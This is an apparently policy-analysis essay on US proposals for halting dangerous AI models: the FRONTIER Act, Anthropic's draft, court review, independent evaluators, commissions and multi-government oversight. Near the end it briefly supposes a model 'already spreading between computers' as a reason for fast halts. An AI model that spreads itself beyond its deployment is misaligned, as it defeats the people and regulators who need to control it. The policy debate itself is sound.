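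Safety advocates strongly objected. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. The judge would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. The events of June gave the company some reason to worry, but it was also proposing the terms on which the government could stop Anthropic’s own products.

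Anthropic at first defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. Hashim reports no specific promise to change the court procedure.

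Anthropic had already described a better version in June. Its Advanced AI Framework (2026) offered lawmakers several options, including a provisional halt for imminent risks that would lapse unless a court upheld it. An official could stop a model the same day and then have perhaps ten days to convince a judge. This would be almost as fast as the FRONTIER Act and would give a wrongly accused company a much earlier court hearing.

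Whether requiring a judge's prior approval improves a firm's incentives depends on which halts the judge prevents. In the earlier invented example, the firm facing the agency that needed permission had a 0.18 chance of a $2 billion halt if it broke the rules and a 0.10 chance if it complied, so complying was worth $160 million. If the judge cut these chances to 0.12 and 0.02, complying would be worth $200 million. If a stricter judge cut them to 0.09 and 0.02, it would be worth only $140 million.

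Both drafts also rely heavily on the word "imminent". In December 2018, aviation officials predicted more 737 MAX crashes. The next one came three months later, but a cautious lawyer might have said in December that none was imminent.

### Evaluators whose findings trigger action

If a Secretary can avoid acting by never finding a risk, one solution is to let somebody else make the finding. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an "independent verification organization" that would report at least every six months. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. State attorneys general, whom the president can't dismiss, could sign up to receive these referrals, so they would know about the risk even if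 the Secretary did nothing.

Congress could strengthen the trigger, for example by letting an evaluator's finding suspend a model for two weeks unless the Secretary publicly overruled it. Political delay would then keep the model suspended rather than running. The Secretary would probably have to keep the power to overrule, because American courts have been wary of letting private bodies bind other companies without government supervision.

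Who chooses and pays the evaluator matters more as the trigger gets stronger. Anthropic's leaked draft would let the developer pay as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing evaluators reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the FRONTIER Act would still let a company pick the friendliest licensed evaluator.

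In its June framework, Anthropic suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. Economists including Esther Duflo found good evidence for a similar system in an experiment with auditors of factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Some auditors worked for the factory that had chosen them. Others were assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and inspectors re-measured some of their readings. The second group was 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The danger of an AI model is harder to re-measure, so the gain might be smaller.

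Licensing also gives the government some control over evaluators. An official appointed by the Secretary would grant and revoke the licences, so an evaluator that kept making unwelcome referrals might fear losing its licence. The bill lists grounds for revocation, such as approving models that turn out not to meet the standard, which should limit abuse. Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verification, sees revocation as a strength because it removes evaluators whose work fails in practice. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, likes that evaluators could update their methods without a new law. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, some in industry called the auditing regime in an earlier draft too aggressive.

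### An independent commission

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can still create an AI commission with several members, staggered terms and its own lawyers, but a president could dismiss a majority of the members just before a vote.

A commission would still help a little, because dismissing three commissioners to save one company would attract more attention than a phone call to the Commerce Secretary. Congress could also require the president to give it notice and reasons before dismissing a commissioner, but this is a weak defence. A similar law covers inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside departments, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without the required notice.

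Comparing a new commission to the Federal Reserve probably wouldn't protect its members in court. The Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's history, which a new commission would lack. Congress could try giving the halt power to the Federal Reserve itself, but halting a chatbot is much more like the bank's supervision of private banks, which Trump's 2025 order on independent agencies already covers, than like its monetary policy.

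Britain has no equivalent constitutional barrier. Parliament could give an AI regulator fixed terms, protection from removal and the power to halt models, if ministers agreed to introduce the bill.

### A legal footing for safety institutes

The *Slaughter* ruling may still let Congress give the director of the American testing body a fixed term and protection from removal, because testing models consists of investigating and informing. The Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to halt a model, but would find it harder to remove a director who reported that the model was dangerous.

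A June draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have established CAISI in law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. July's FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. It creates an Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Commerce Secretary would choose this official without Senate confirmation, and the bill authorises no budget for the office. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before ordering a halt but could ignore the advice.

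A duty to publish may matter more than the director's job security. Congress could require officials to publish a summary of every test within, say, 30 days. If they withheld something for security reasons, they would have to disclose that the test existed and explain the omission. The FRONTIER Act already calls for companies to explain what they remove from their own safety reports, so it would be odd to expect less of the government. Published results would make it harder for a Secretary to ignore a serious danger or invent one.

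UK AISI publishes on American models and still gets early access to them, which suggests that developers would keep cooperating with voluntary tests even if they expected embarrassing results to come out. A legal right of access would be safer than relying on goodwill. Funding is a harder problem, because Congress can cut an annual budget, and fees from developers would make the institute depend on the firms it tests.

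Congress can also obtain secret results without a new law. Before the November elections, House Democrats were preparing for a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena documents, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

### More than one government

Another approach is to give several governments the power to halt a model, so that when one protects a favoured firm, the others can still act. Suppose three governments decide independently about the same model, and each would halt it with probability 0.25 if it were dangerous and 0.10 if it were safe. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58, for the dangerous model and 1 − 0.90³, or about 0.27, for the safe one. The gap grows from 0.15 to 0.31, so a firm gains more by being safe, but the chance of an unjustified halt nearly triples.

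The real benefit would be smaller, because a halt in California or the EU covers only one market and costs the firm less than a worldwide one. Governments also influence each other, as when American officials threaten tariffs over European digital rules. Governments could reduce unjustified orders by agreeing on shared grounds for a halt, perhaps through something like Britain's proposed Manchester Compact.

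A regulator can share evidence with other countries even when its orders have no force there. The EU's AI Act lets EU regulators share incident reports with American officials, although the duty to report has important limits, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce the states' role in this system. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the bill is meant to override. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, wants uniform national standards, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. Developers would escape few existing duties, because the June draft closely followed those three laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.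 The states would mainly lose the power to impose stricter rules.

The bill does not affect general consumer law, so a state attorney general could still ask a judge to stop a company that lied about safety. Anthropic's leaked draft would block more of these suits than the bill would. In June the company had argued that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework.

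### The case against insulation

Some people think the government should not have such powers at all. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls only work on things officials can count and inspect. A user of a cloud model needs little more than an email address, can hide their location, and could get answers through an American friend. The institute also argues that all software has flaws, so a government that halts a model whenever someone reports a flaw can halt any model. Once one administration has used this power, every later one can use it against any company it finds inconvenient.

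The point about abuse applies to a law that stops a model for everyone, though the point about borders doesn't. But Commerce already has the export power and has used it. If Congress passes nothing, companies will still face letters like Lutnick's, with no published criteria. A narrow statute could do more than the present arrangement to provide the "durable and predictable" rules that R Street itself wants.

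David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, mocked Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. The comparison also favours the plan more than Sacks intended, because California's DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars about three weeks after a serious accident.

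The democratic objection is stronger. A halt on a leading AI firm could affect national defence, the stock market and millions of users. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private evaluator would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Technical experts can estimate the risk and the benefits, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for benefits such as new medicines. It would be better for evaluators to report the size of the risk and for an elected government to weigh it against the benefits and put its reasons on record.

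A body independent of ministers could still be influenced by industry, because most of the experts work for, used to work for, or might like to work for the companies they would judge. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Waiting periods before an evaluator's staff can join a developer would help. But ministers listen to the industry too, and a few calls from technology leaders reportedly helped to delay Trump's executive order in May. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to check whoever makes the decision rather than to prefer ministers.

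Ministers can act fast, as Commerce did in June, barely a day after Amazon's warning. Independent bodies can act fast too. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop two days after first questioning the company. But a commission that had to hold a hearing and a vote might be too slow if a model was already spreading between computers, which is a good reason to let one official start a halt alone. There is much less hurry once the model is off, so the law could require that official to get the agreement of a judge or an evaluator before lifting the halt.
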